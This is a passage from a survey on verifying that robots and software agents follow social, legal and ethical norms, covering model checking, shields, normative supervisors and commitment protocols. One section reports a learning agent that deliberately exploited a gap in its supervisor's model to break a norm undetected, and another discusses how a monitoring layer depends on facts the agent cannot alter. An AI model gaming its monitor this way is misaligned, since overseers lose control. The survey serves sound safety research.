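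Researchers disagree about whether process algebra is necessary. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates the rules into classical logic, which it presents as simpler and more versatile because a robot can also use the translated rules to work out its current obligations. Getir Yaman and colleagues reply that first-order logic could establish whether rules are consistent but not support model checking of an agent, while temporal logic could support model checking but not establish consistency. Their claim about temporal logic seems too strong, because programs can test temporal formulas for contradictions. However, such a test would find the clash between the drone's two rules only if it considered the circumstances in which both apply, since the rules are consistent as long as the battery stays charged.

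### A care robot, a fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues work through the whole method with a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. Three of its rules are:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | Meal time arrives | Inform the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind them later |
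| Smoke | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Fall | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

The fall and smoke rules can clash. If the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, the robot may not call before minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call within two minutes. It cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues give this window as three minutes and say the ban on calling also lasts three minutes, but neither figure fits the rules they print. For example, if the alarm sounds at minute 2.5, the robot can call between minutes 4 and 4.5 without breaking either rule.

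The repair to the fall rule cuts the ban to one minute, so an alarm after the fall always leaves at least a minute to call. But the robot may then override any refusal after a minute, even when there is no fire.

The repaired rules can also clash when the events happen in the other order. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, and the user falls and refuses help at minute 1.5, before the robot has called. The call is due by minute 2, but the ban lasts until minute 2.5. In general, the rules still clash if a refused fall comes more than a minute after the alarm and the robot has not yet called. A robot that always calls within a minute of a smoke alarm avoids this clash. It still counts as a conflict under the formal definition, because a slower robot can obey both rules until the user refuses help and then be unable to keep obeying both.

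Adding a smoke exception to the fall rule would handle this case if the robot had a measure for smoke. It wouldn't replace the shorter ban, because the robot checks the rule's measures at the moment of the fall and would miss a fire that starts later.

The logic-based check found a different fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the original rule also forbade the robot to call for help when the user was unconscious. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive. If the user is unresponsive, the ordinary duty to call within four minutes applies. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

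With the rules settled, the checker turns to the design. In the faulty design mentioned earlier, where the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency, the robot has told the user that it is time to eat and has gone to fetch ingredients when the user falls. The counterexample continues from there:

`HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients, tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport`

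Each tock here is one minute. The user assents, so the robot must call within four minutes, but it calls after five. Three minutes pass before it abandons its errand. If it abandoned the errand immediately and the remaining steps took the same time as before, it would call after two minutes and comply.

### The drone and the dressing robot

For the 2025 journal paper, Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology to write rules for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot. The team added some rules of its own and ran all the checks.

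| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design violated | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that every reported conflict and redundancy was real. Many arose because different people had written similar rules, sometimes using different names for the same capability. The team could check only a minority of the revised rules against the designs, because the experts had been free to imagine abilities that the modelled robots didn't have.

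When its battery is critical, the drone should fly home, unless someone is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum, in which case it should sound its alarm. The drone broke this rule because its design sent it home without looking again for people.

The dressing robot's violation came from a conflict between two requirements. If the user abandoned dressing, one rule gave them two minutes to agree to another attempt before the robot called support. The design also required any call to support to go through within a minute. The checker found a case in which the user had fallen and agreed to a call, the robot had begun to make it, and dressing was then abandoned. The robot had to complete the call within a minute, but the rule on abandoned dressing blocked it for two. An expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, so the team concluded that the design should allow more time.

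However, the printed rule about falls contains the same one-minute limit, so changing only the design would make the robot break that rule instead. The two rules had passed the conflict check because both can still be satisfied if the user agrees to try dressing again within the minute, which is up to the user. Under the definition used, rules conflict only if no lawful continuation exists. The robot need not be able to bring that continuation about, so a rule set can pass the check and still leave a robot unable to comply by itself.

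The checks are slow but practical at this size. Only 49 of the 210 possible pairs among the dressing robot's 21 rules needed checking, because the rules in the other pairs shared no capabilities. With the experts' deadlines, the conflict and redundancy checks took at most 2,300 seconds in total. With deadlines four times as long, they took up to 19,123 seconds (over five hours), and with deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on all 49 pairs did not finish within six hours. Longer deadlines slow the checks because every extra tock adds states for each combination of values that the measures might take. Conformance checks on the designs took 14 seconds for the drone's two rules and 863 seconds for four of the dressing robot's. These rules had deadlines of seconds or minutes, and a norm about renewing consent every week would need a coarser clock.

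### From the model to the code

A proof about a diagram does not cover code written by hand from it, so a programmer could reintroduce the delay that the checker found in the care robot without invalidating the proof. The Liverpool group avoids this gap by checking the program itself. The York group's approach is to generate the program from the verified model. Calinescu and colleagues write that existing tools can automate this step, so that the guarantees carry over to the robot.

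This is a good answer for the generated code. It moves trust from each programmer to a single generator, which people can test or verify once and then use for many robots. But the generator has to preserve the timing of events as well as their order, and it doesn't produce all the code on the robot. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) noted that RoboTool produced C++ code for state machines and controllers but could not yet deploy it automatically in ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, a later tutorial on a related notation, still shows a person connecting the generated code to the robot's programming interface.

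The dressing robot's model also contains an operation, Dress, that represents little more than how long dressing can take. The software that moves the arms comes from outside the model, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof if the new version keeps to the model's times and events. If they change the state machines, they have to rerun the checks and regenerate the code. Changing one rule takes less work, because the checker compares each rule with the design separately and only has to recheck the pairs that involve the new version.

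Learned components fit this scheme less well, because developers don't draw a neural network's behaviour as a state machine before training it, so the model has to come from the trained network. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock include such networks in RoboChart models and combine ordinary verification tools with tools made for neural networks to prove properties of the control software as a whole. Their method is for trained, fully connected ReLU networks used for control, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer and outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. In a thesis, Attala demonstrated the approach on a Segway robot, with a network in place of a conventional feedback controller. Controlling a Segway is a much smaller problem than recognising from camera images that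 someone has fallen.

Further training changes the network, so the old model no longer describes it. Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that developers cannot fully verify a system before deployment if it keeps learning in operation. As future work, they propose checking such agents' decisions at run time. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) already enforce SLEEC rules at run time in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*.

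## Norm layers that fit any decision mechanism

Developers who cannot model a learning agent can still control what it does by placing a norm layer between its decision mechanism and the world. The layer checks each action the agent chooses and blocks any that would break a norm. The proof then only has to cover the layer. The decision mechanism could be a BDI program, a planner or a neural network, and developers could swap one for another without repeating the proof.

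Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher of the Liverpool group worked out an early version of this approach with Birna van Riemsdijk and Koen Hindriks at Delft. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot that joins different teams in different emergencies. One team may require it to report each searched room before it leaves, and another may let it move rubble only under human supervision. Nobody can write plans in advance for every combination of rules, so the robot needs a general mechanism that adapts its behaviour to whatever norms it is given.

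### Filtering and inserting actions

The framework describes an agent with two components. The first is a transition function T, where T(a, s) = s′ means that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and T(a, s) is undefined if the agent cannot perform a in s. The second is the abstract decision mechanism, Dec, which is the set of steps the agent might take if it had no norms. Dec does not include how the agent arrives at those steps.

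Norms start as temporal formulas, which a standard translation breaks into rules that the layer can check one step at a time. The two simplest forms are an obligation and a prohibition:

φ ⇒ X done(a)

φ ⇒ X ¬done(a)

If φ holds now, the first rule requires the next action to be a, and the second forbids it from being a. The rescue robot's norm covers a longer period, so the translation adds a marker that means "report still due". While the marker is set, the robot may not leave the room, and each step must either keep the marker or be the report. The framework leaves out norms that require only that something happen eventually.

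In a revised version, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, give the layer these rules for a set of norms N:

1. **Filter.** If some steps in Dec satisfy N, the agent takes one of them.
2. **Insert.** If none do, the agent takes any step that T allows and that satisfies N.
3. **Stop.** If there is no such step either, the agent halts.

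They also give every agent an action called *wait*, with T(wait, s) = s. An agent can therefore let time pass without halting, for example when a norm forbids its only other action now but will permit it a moment later.

The layer must be able to insert actions because a robot whose own plans never include reporting must still report. The 2013 version inserted only actions that some norm mentioned as required. The 2015 version allows any compliant action, so if an agent has finished its work and Dec offers nothing more, the layer lets it perform any action it is capable of, even if it has no norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that allowing only *wait* here would solve this problem.

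### Weak and strong compliance

An agent complies weakly if every step it takes satisfies its norms, except that it may halt. It complies strongly if it also never has to halt:

Weak: for every trace and every i, step i is *stop* or step i satisfies N.

Strong: for every trace and every i, step i satisfies N.

(Alechina, Dastani and Logan use "weakly compliant" differently, for traces on which every breach is repaired.)

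Every agent behind the layer is weakly compliant with every set of norms, since the first two rules only allow steps that satisfy N. This is true almost by definition, and would also be true of a layer that always halted. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore proved two further properties. Without norms, the agent behaves as it did before, up to the point where it would have finished, and whenever a compliant step is possible, the layer allows one.

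They illustrate the weakness of weak compliance with a robot in a care facility. The family wants it to leave the patient's room as soon as they come in, and the physician wants it to hold a device as soon as he or she asks:

family ⇒ X done(leave)

requestHold ⇒ X done(hold)

If both conditions hold, the robot would have to perform two actions at once, so it halts. It is weakly compliant, but it has neither left nor taken the device, and both the family and the physician would reasonably say that it disobeyed them.

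A state is in conflict if no possible next step satisfies the norms. This can happen because a norm requires an action the agent cannot perform, because one norm requires what another forbids, or because two norms require different actions at the same time. The main theorem is:

*An agent strongly complies with N if and only if none of its traces under N reaches a state in conflict.*

The agent halts only when no compliant step exists, which is the definition of a conflict. The theorem is still useful because it turns a claim about infinite traces into a search for bad states. Unlike weak compliance, strong compliance depends on the decision mechanism, since one agent may reach a conflict that another avoids. To cover every decision mechanism, a verifier could let Dec contain every step that T allows and check that no compliant path reaches a conflict.

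For some kinds of norm, no search is needed:

| All the norms are | Is every agent strongly compliant? |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions on actions | Yes, because it can always wait |
| Obligations to act next | Yes, if it can perform each action whenever the norm requires it, and no two norms apply at once |
| Orderings, such as "report before leaving" | Yes, though it may wait forever and never leave |

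The care robot fails the second condition for obligations because the family may arrive just as the physician asks for help. Each row also covers only one kind of norm. In a set that mixes obligations and prohibitions, a prohibition may rule out the action that an obligation requires.

The result for prohibitions is the strongest because it holds for any agent with any abilities, but it relies heavily on the assumption that T(*wait*, s) = s, meaning that nothing changes while the agent waits. This is false for an aircraft in flight or a car on a motorway. The norms also regulate actions rather than states, so the delivery robot's ban on being in the restricted area would become a ban on entering it without a permit. The robot that lost its permit on the way through the gate obeyed that ban.

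### Permitted steps that lead to a trap

The layer checks only the next step. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues chose this because checking further ahead takes more computation, and they accept that the layer cannot always prevent conflicts. Suppose the care robot is in the corridor, and the family and the physician are both in the patient's room, ready to make their demands. No norm forbids the robot from entering, so the layer permits it, and the demands then put the robot in conflict.

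That robot can at least halt. Suppose instead that the delivery robot's restricted area has two entrances. One is a door where an attendant locks the permit before letting the robot in, and turns the robot away if the dispatcher has withdrawn the permit. The other is a one-way conveyor belt that carries the robot inside whatever it does, and the dispatcher can still withdraw the permit during the ride.

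| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Wait | Depot |
| Depot | Use the staffed door | Inside, Depot |
| Depot | Board the belt | Belt start |
| Belt start | Any | Belt end |
| Belt end | Any | Inside, Trespassing |
| Inside | Leave | Depot |
| Trespassing | Leave | Depot |

A filter that looks one step ahead lets the robot board the belt, because being on the belt breaks no norm. It also permits the move from Belt start to Belt end. At Belt end, every action, including doing nothing, may lead to Trespassing, so the filter can no longer rule out a violation by blocking actions.

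A shield avoids this by working backwards from the violations before the robot starts. It treats the robot's situation as a safety game, in which the robot chooses an action, the environment chooses among the possible results, and the robot wins if it never reaches a violation. The calculation begins with all states that are not violations, then repeatedly removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set:

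- W₀ = {Depot, Belt start, Belt end, Inside}
- W₁ = {Depot, Belt start, Inside}, because every action at Belt end may lead to Trespassing
- W₂ = {Depot, Inside}, because every action at Belt start leads to Belt end

Nothing more drops out. At the depot the robot can wait or use the door, and from inside it can leave. In general,

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s in Wᵢ : some action in s has all its possible results in Wᵢ}

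and the set that remains is the winning region, W. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie in W, so it blocks the belt and permits the door.

An agent that starts in W always has a permitted action, and every permitted action keeps it in W. Any decision mechanism behind the shield is therefore strongly compliant, whatever mix of prohibitions and short-term obligations the norms contain. If the starting state is not in W, no shield exists, and the developers have to change the norms, the robot or the building.

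### Shields for learning agents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Bloem and others had already proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. A learning agent also needs one during training, because it has to try actions before it knows what they do.

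In the main example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank with little energy by opening and closing the inlet valve. It doesn't know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, while users draw off up to one litre per second.

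The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres, and a tank at 94 could then reach 100. It also makes the agent keep the valve open until the level reaches four litres, since the tank could lose three litres before the valve may open again. The heater doesn't appear in the game. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield needs only a coarse model of what matters to the norms, so the model can be much simpler than the environment in which the agent learns.

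A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The shield has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

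Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield always leaves at least one action available and that every resulting trace satisfies the norms. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. The shield blocks such an action even if the real environment never behaves that way. For example, the delivery robot's shield would block the belt even if the dispatcher had never withdrawn a permit.

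These results assume that the environment stays within the model. The construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. In the water-tank game, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such departures into a single state from which the agent can never lose. A shield built this way would permit every action after the tank's first unexpected behaviour, when protection might matter most. An engineer could add a fallback, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

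Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties, meaning norms whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps. A duty to deliver a parcel within ten steps qualifies, but a duty to deliver it eventually does not.

Researchers have since adapted shielding to many other settings. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses shields with agents controlled by deep neural networks. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues cite versions for continuous environments, for agents that see only part of their surroundings, for groups of agents, and for cases where no model is available at the start.

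### Norms that allow a small risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however unlikely. In an uncertain environment, this may rule out most useful actions, so developers may prefer a norm such as "the probability of a collision must be at most 10 per cent".

The usual method, called a δ-shield, compares each action's risk with the lowest risk achievable in the current state. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take an action whose risk is at most double that minimum. But the shield calculates each action's risk by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 4 per cent, and the agent takes an action that raises it to 8 per cent. In the next state, the minimum is 8 per cent, so the shield permits an action that raises it to 16 per cent. The agent has broken the 10 per cent limit through two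 permitted actions. Heck and colleagues conclude that δ-shields give no safety guarantee.

They also prove that no shield can fully solve the problem. In their example, an agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and one that always leads to a violation, and the norm allows a violation probability of at most 0.5. An agent that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms complies, but an agent that takes it in both always ends in a violation. If the shield permits the dangerous action in both rooms, it fails to stop the second agent. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would have complied.

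The shield observes only the room the agent has entered, while compliance also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, which is determined by the agent's decision mechanism. A layer can still guarantee a limit on risk for any agent, but only by sometimes blocking agents that already comply.

Heck and colleagues propose shields that record the agent's history and track the risk it has taken. A pessimistic version assumes the worst case for the paths the agent didn't take, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Another version starts cautiously and permits more as it observes more histories. It is safe throughout and much more permissive, but it may need many histories.

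*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shielding with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on agents learning to cross a slippery grid with lava on it. The shielded agents quickly earned high rewards with few violations. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Exact probabilities are often unavailable, so *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that the shield always leave an allowed action for every set of probabilities that the model admits.

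### The normative supervisor

A shield has to be recomputed when the norms change, and it gives no guidance when the agent cannot avoid breaking a norm. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes a layer designed for both situations, which Neufeld and colleagues call a normative supervisor. The supervisor represents norms in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which some rules can override others.

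At each step, the supervisor turns the agent's observations into facts and combines them with the norms. A theorem prover derives the agent's obligations, and the supervisor removes the actions that would break one. If no actions are left, it offers those that break the fewest norms. The agent then takes whichever available action it rates highest. The supervisor doesn't guarantee even weak compliance, because it lets the agent break norms when no compliant action exists. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' layer would halt in that case.

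Neufeld made this choice because of contrary-to-duty obligations, norms that apply once another norm has been broken. In one game, a merchant carries wood and ore through a forest with bandits. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas but must hand over the goods if attacked, and the only way out of the home area is through a dangerous one. Neufeld worked out that a temporal formula requiring full compliance would keep the merchant at home, while one that also accepted repaired violations would let the merchant walk through a second dangerous area that was easy to avoid. With the supervisor, the merchant crossed the first area, gave up the goods, and then took the safe route around the second. Neufeld concedes that a more elaborate system of temporal formulas might also produce this behavior.

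Neufeld also tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and eating them earns points. The norm forbade eating ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the supervised agent ate none in 1,000 games, but it won only 46.6 per cent of them, compared with 68.5 per cent without the supervisor. Its average score fell from 442 to 25.

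In the full maze, an agent trained to hunt ghosts still won about 91 per cent of its games under supervision, and ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld traced these violations to positions where the agent had no compliant move, nearly always because it was trapped between two edible ghosts. The supervisor had permitted the moves that led to these positions, as the filter did at the conveyor belt. Neufeld compares this with a self-driving car that follows a one-way street to a private road, where it must either trespass or reverse illegally.

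A programmer can add rules that keep the agent out of such traps. When Neufeld forbade the agent to enter the cells with power pellets, it ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9 per cent of its games. One reason was that the agent had learned its strategy without the rule, so it kept preferring moves that the supervisor blocked, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still. The layer can therefore keep an agent compliant whatever its decision mechanism, but the agent may be of little use unless it has learned to act under the layer's rules.

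The supervisor is fast enough for a game, since the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average in these tests. Finding the lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on this work with a learning agent supervised by several advisers. The advisers represent stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer, and argue about which norms apply. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees for future work.

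### Institutions that block violations

A norm layer can also be part of the environment where agents interact. Ticket gates at a station stop anyone without a ticket, however passengers make decisions. Researchers call this kind of prevention "regimentation" and the use of sanctions "enforcement".

*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues) presents a programming language for institutions that do both. The institution's program lists the facts of the shared environment, the effects of each action, and the rules that define violations. In the paper's simulated train station, a passenger on the platform without a ticket commits an ordinary violation and pays a ten-euro fine. Being on a train without a ticket is a special violation, written viol⊥, which the program never allows to occur. When an agent attempts an action, the program calculates the resulting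 facts, applies the rules, and blocks the action if viol⊥ follows.

Dastani and colleagues prove that a passenger without a ticket cannot enter the platform and then board a train:

(¬platform ∧ ¬train ∧ ¬ticket) → [enter; embark] ⊥

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the right-hand side means that the sequence in brackets cannot be completed. Entering moves the passenger but doesn't provide a ticket, so boarding would put the passenger on the train without one, which counts as viol⊥. The proof uses only the station's rules, so it covers every passenger. A passenger whose program is to enter and then board will pay ten euros and be unable to board.

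Institutions have an important advantage over the other layers when their own program determines what each action does, as in an online auction or a simulated station. The description of the effects is then correct by definition, whereas a shield relies on a model of the effects that may be wrong. Institutions lose this advantage when the agents are physical robots, because no program determines how far a robot slides on a wet floor.

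Blocking also has limits. The station can keep a passenger off the train but cannot make the passenger buy a ticket. Checking everyone at the platform would cause queues, so the example uses fines there. Dastani and colleagues also object that regimentation sharply reduces agents' autonomy, and their language lets the programmer choose which norms to regiment.

### What "any decision mechanism" still assumes

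Outside such institutions, someone has to model the effects of actions correctly. One of Neufeld's agents ate a forbidden ghost without the supervisor detecting a violation. The agent and a ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same time, and the game made the ghost edible before deciding which of them would eat the other. The supervisor's rules covered only ghosts that were already edible. When Neufeld trained an agent in the small maze with the supervisor running, it learned to cause this situation deliberately, and ate a ghost in roughly one game in seven. A hand-written program might never have run into this gap, but learning from rewards reinforces behaviour that exploits it. Errors in the model of the effects therefore matter more for some decision mechanisms than for others, even though the proof treats all mechanisms alike.

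The layer also needs a correct labelling function, since it cannot apply the care robot's norms without correct information on whether the family has arrived. Labelling can go wrong with any decision mechanism, but a mechanism that can influence the facts behind the labels can also influence what the layer permits. Neufeld's supervisor receives its facts from the agent, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume that the agent's own state accurately represents its environment. To be independent of the agent, the layer must get its facts from sensors or software that the agent cannot alter.

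Finally, every action that matters has to pass through the layer before it takes effect. Dastani and colleagues assume that the institution can observe everything its agents do in the shared environment. Engineers would have to show that a robot's motors accept commands only from the layer, or that an agent built on a language model can act only through tools that the layer checks. A layer that inserts actions must also be able to carry them out, even if the decision mechanism has crashed.

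Under these assumptions, developers can retrain the decision mechanism or replace it, even with a completely new neural network, and the proof still holds. They have to recompute the shield if they change the norms or anything that affects the outcomes of the agent's actions. For example, a robot's shield could become invalid if the robot starts carrying heavier parcels that lengthen its braking distance.

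## Judging agents whose internals are hidden

A norm layer works with any decision mechanism, but someone has to place it between the agent and the world. In an online market, the agents belong to many owners, who write them as they like and may keep the code secret. The market's software can reject an invalid bid, but it cannot make a buyer's agent pay from a bank account the market doesn't control. Researchers call such a system open because no single authority builds its agents or decides what they do.

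In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that compliance in an open system can only concern conduct that others can observe. His practical reason was that nobody can check what an agent believes or intends without seeing how it is built, so a standard that refers only to beliefs and intentions cannot bind strangers' agents. His philosophical reason was that communication is public by nature. For example, someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they meant by it, and a shopper who presses "submit" has authorised a charge.

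*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) continues this line of work and gives an example from football. A referee can make something a foul by saying "foul", but a player cannot, because they have different roles, which everyone on the pitch knows.

### Commitments in a fish market

*Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (Venkatraman and Singh, 1999) turned this view into a method for checking conduct. Its example is an auction in which the auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish. Each bidder answers Yes or No, and silence counts as No. If exactly one bidder says Yes, that bidder gets the fish at that price. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody says Yes and raises it if several do.

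The method gives each message a public meaning in terms of commitments. A commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, context, p), meaning the debtor owes it to the creditor to make p true. The context is the group in which the commitment arises, here the market.

| Message | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|
| The auctioneer announces a price | The auctioneer owes a bidder the fish if that bidder alone says Yes |
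| A bidder says Yes | The bidder owes the auctioneer that price if the fish arrive |
| A bidder says No | None |
| The auctioneer delivers the fish | Discharges the auctioneer's commitment |
| The bidder pays | Discharges the bidder's commitment |

A debtor can also cancel a commitment or delegate it to another agent. A creditor can release the debtor or assign the debt to a new creditor. Further commitments, called metacommitments, determine when an agent may take these actions. For example, the bidder doesn't have to pay for spoiled fish, and the auctioneer doesn't have to sell if several bidders say Yes.

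The protocol does not require agents to behave sensibly. An auctioneer who raises the price after everyone has said No acts foolishly but breaks no commitment. Venkatraman and Singh left such requirements out so that agents could take part even if their designers couldn't show that the agents were rational.

### Checking a record of messages

No central computer routes the messages in such a market, so nobody has a complete record of them in order. Each agent therefore keeps a list of counters, one for every agent including itself. It adds one to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message, and attaches the whole list to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it also raises any of its counters that are lower than those in the message. In the example run, the auctioneer first asks for 50 and then for 40:

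| Message | Counters [auctioneer, bidder 1, bidder 2] |
|---|---|
| Auctioneer to bidder 1, "50" | [1, 0, 0] |
| Auctioneer to bidder 2, "50" | [2, 0, 0] |
| Bidder 1, "No" | [1, 2, 0] |
| Bidder 2, "No" | [2, 0, 2] |
| Auctioneer to bidder 1, "40" | [5, 2, 2] |
| Auctioneer to bidder 2, "40" | [6, 2, 2] |
| Bidder 1, "Yes" | [5, 4, 2] |

One message is later than another if at least one of its counters is higher and none is lower. Bidder 1's Yes is later than the offer of 40, so the bidder had received the new price before answering. The two Nos have no order because each has a counter that is higher than the matching counter in the other, so neither bidder could have been responding to the other.

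An observer arranges the messages in this order and runs a model checker on the result. For the successful bid, the condition to check is, in simplified form,

G (fish → F money)

which means that if the fish arrive, payment eventually follows. Model checking usually starts from a program and covers all its traces, but here it covers only the one execution that the observer has recorded. Because some messages have no order, one record may fit an exponential number of possible sequences. Venkatraman and Singh proved that the checker doesn't have to try them all, since the messages that create and finally settle a commitment always have a definite order.

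The formula sets no deadline for payment. If the record ends after the fish arrive but before payment, the check fails, even though the money may still arrive. A practical market would therefore need a time limit.

If a bidder backs out of a successful bid, the auctioneer can tell immediately. In general, a creditor sees both the message that creates a commitment and the one that resolves it. The protocol keeps this true when agents transfer commitments. For example, a bidder who delegates payment to another agent must tell both that agent and the auctioneer.

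Bidders have less information. Suppose bidder 1 says Yes and receives no fish. The auctioneer may have cheated, or bidder 2 may also have said Yes, which would release the auctioneer from the obligation to supply the fish. Bidder 1 cannot tell from its own messages which happened, but the two bidders can find out by pooling their records. In a traditional fish market, everyone shouts, so anyone within earshot can check.

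The method assumes that every message arrives and that agents are not malicious and do not forge timestamps. These are strong assumptions for a market of strangers. If a payment message is lost, an honest bidder appears not to have paid. A dishonest bidder could also deny having received the fish. Venkatraman and Singh left malicious agents to future work, but suggested that a market might require certified message logs before it penalises anyone. They also assumed that a "proxy" in front of each agent enforces the order of turns, so that nobody bids before hearing a price. This proxy is a simple norm layer, so the method does not rely entirely on observation.

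### Falsifying without verifying

The main limit, which Venkatraman and Singh acknowledge, is that an observer can "only falsify (but not verify)" the claim that designers built the agents correctly. One violation refutes the claim, but compliant traces, however many, don't show what the agent would do in other circumstances.

Suppose one bidding agent always pays and another pays unless the price is above 1,000. If no bucket has ever sold for more than 200, their records could be identical. However long an agent's record of good conduct is, someone could write a program that produces that record and then defaults. An observer who knew that the agent had only a few internal states could rule out some of these programs, but would then already know something about its internals.

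A record of violations is still useful. Venkatraman and Singh suggest that the wronged agent could ask the offender to honour its commitments, report it to the market for a penalty, or warn other agents. These measures give owners a reason to build compliant agents, but they don't show that any particular owner has done so.

### What each kind of information can establish

Frank Guerin and Jeremy Pitt considered what a verifier would need before people could let agents take on legally binding contracts. Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, classify the possible kinds of verification by the information available, which may be the agent's internals, its observable behaviour or the normative specifications. The classification also depends on how the agents' communication language defines the meaning of its messages. The methods described so far fit their three kinds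 of information as follows:

| Information available | What a verifier can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's internals, with the norms | This agent will always comply, under stated assumptions | A model checker explores a BDI program |
| Observed behaviour, with the norms | This agent has broken a norm, or has not broken one so far | An auctioneer finds that a bidder has backed out |
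| The norms alone | What follows if every agent complies | A sole bidder who says Yes gets the fish |

A specification of an agent's behaviour can sometimes be used in place of its code. In *Towards verifying compliance in agent-based Web service*, Lomuscio, Qu and Solanki used a model checker to examine web services governed by contracts. Their method requires a description of what the participants do, so it is closer to the proofs from design models than to the fish market. If an agent's owner supplies such a description, the market's operators can try to prove that the described behaviour complies with the norms, but they still have to trust that the agent follows the description.

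Guerin and Pitt used their framework to identify languages that allow verification when the agents' internals are private. Commitments are one suitable vocabulary. Torroni, Yolum and colleagues compare commitments with another, which uses logical formulas to describe how the participants expect an interaction to proceed. Both refer to things an outsider can observe, whereas the standard languages of the 1990s referred to the sender's state of mind.

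### "Tell others only what you believe"

In the agent communication language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, an agent that sends the message *inform φ* must believe φ. Wooldridge (1999) pointed out in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that checking conformance therefore becomes a program verification problem. The verifier has to show that the program believes φ whenever it sends the message, but nobody knew how to work out which beliefs of this kind an arbitrary program has.

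Suppose a program has a variable called `rain` with the value 1. That could be its belief about the weather, a guess, or a value left over from a test. Even the full source code might not show which, because the language standard didn't define which features of a program count as beliefs. Singh likewise held that how an agent is built does not determine a unique set of beliefs. The problem with these norms is therefore partly one of definition, which access to the code would not solve. BDI languages avoid this problem by specifying which data are beliefs, but an open market cannot require all its members to use them.

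Wooldridge restored verifiability by replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. A program's local state consists of the line it has reached and the values of all its variables. The program knows φ if φ is true at every moment when it is in that local state. In symbols, write g ~ᵢ g′ if agent i has the same local state in the two states g and g′ of the whole system. Then:

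Kᵢ φ is true in g if φ is true in every g′ with g ~ᵢ g′.

The norm for informing becomes

done(informᵢ φ) → Kᵢ φ

where the left-hand side means that agent i is sending the message. This definition works even if the program has no component labelled "beliefs" or "knowledge". Wooldridge's example is a short program with one variable, x, that takes these steps:

1. Set x to 5.
2. Unless x is 5, tell the other agent that x is not 5.
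3. Promise the other agent not to send the message "x > 6" until x equals 7.
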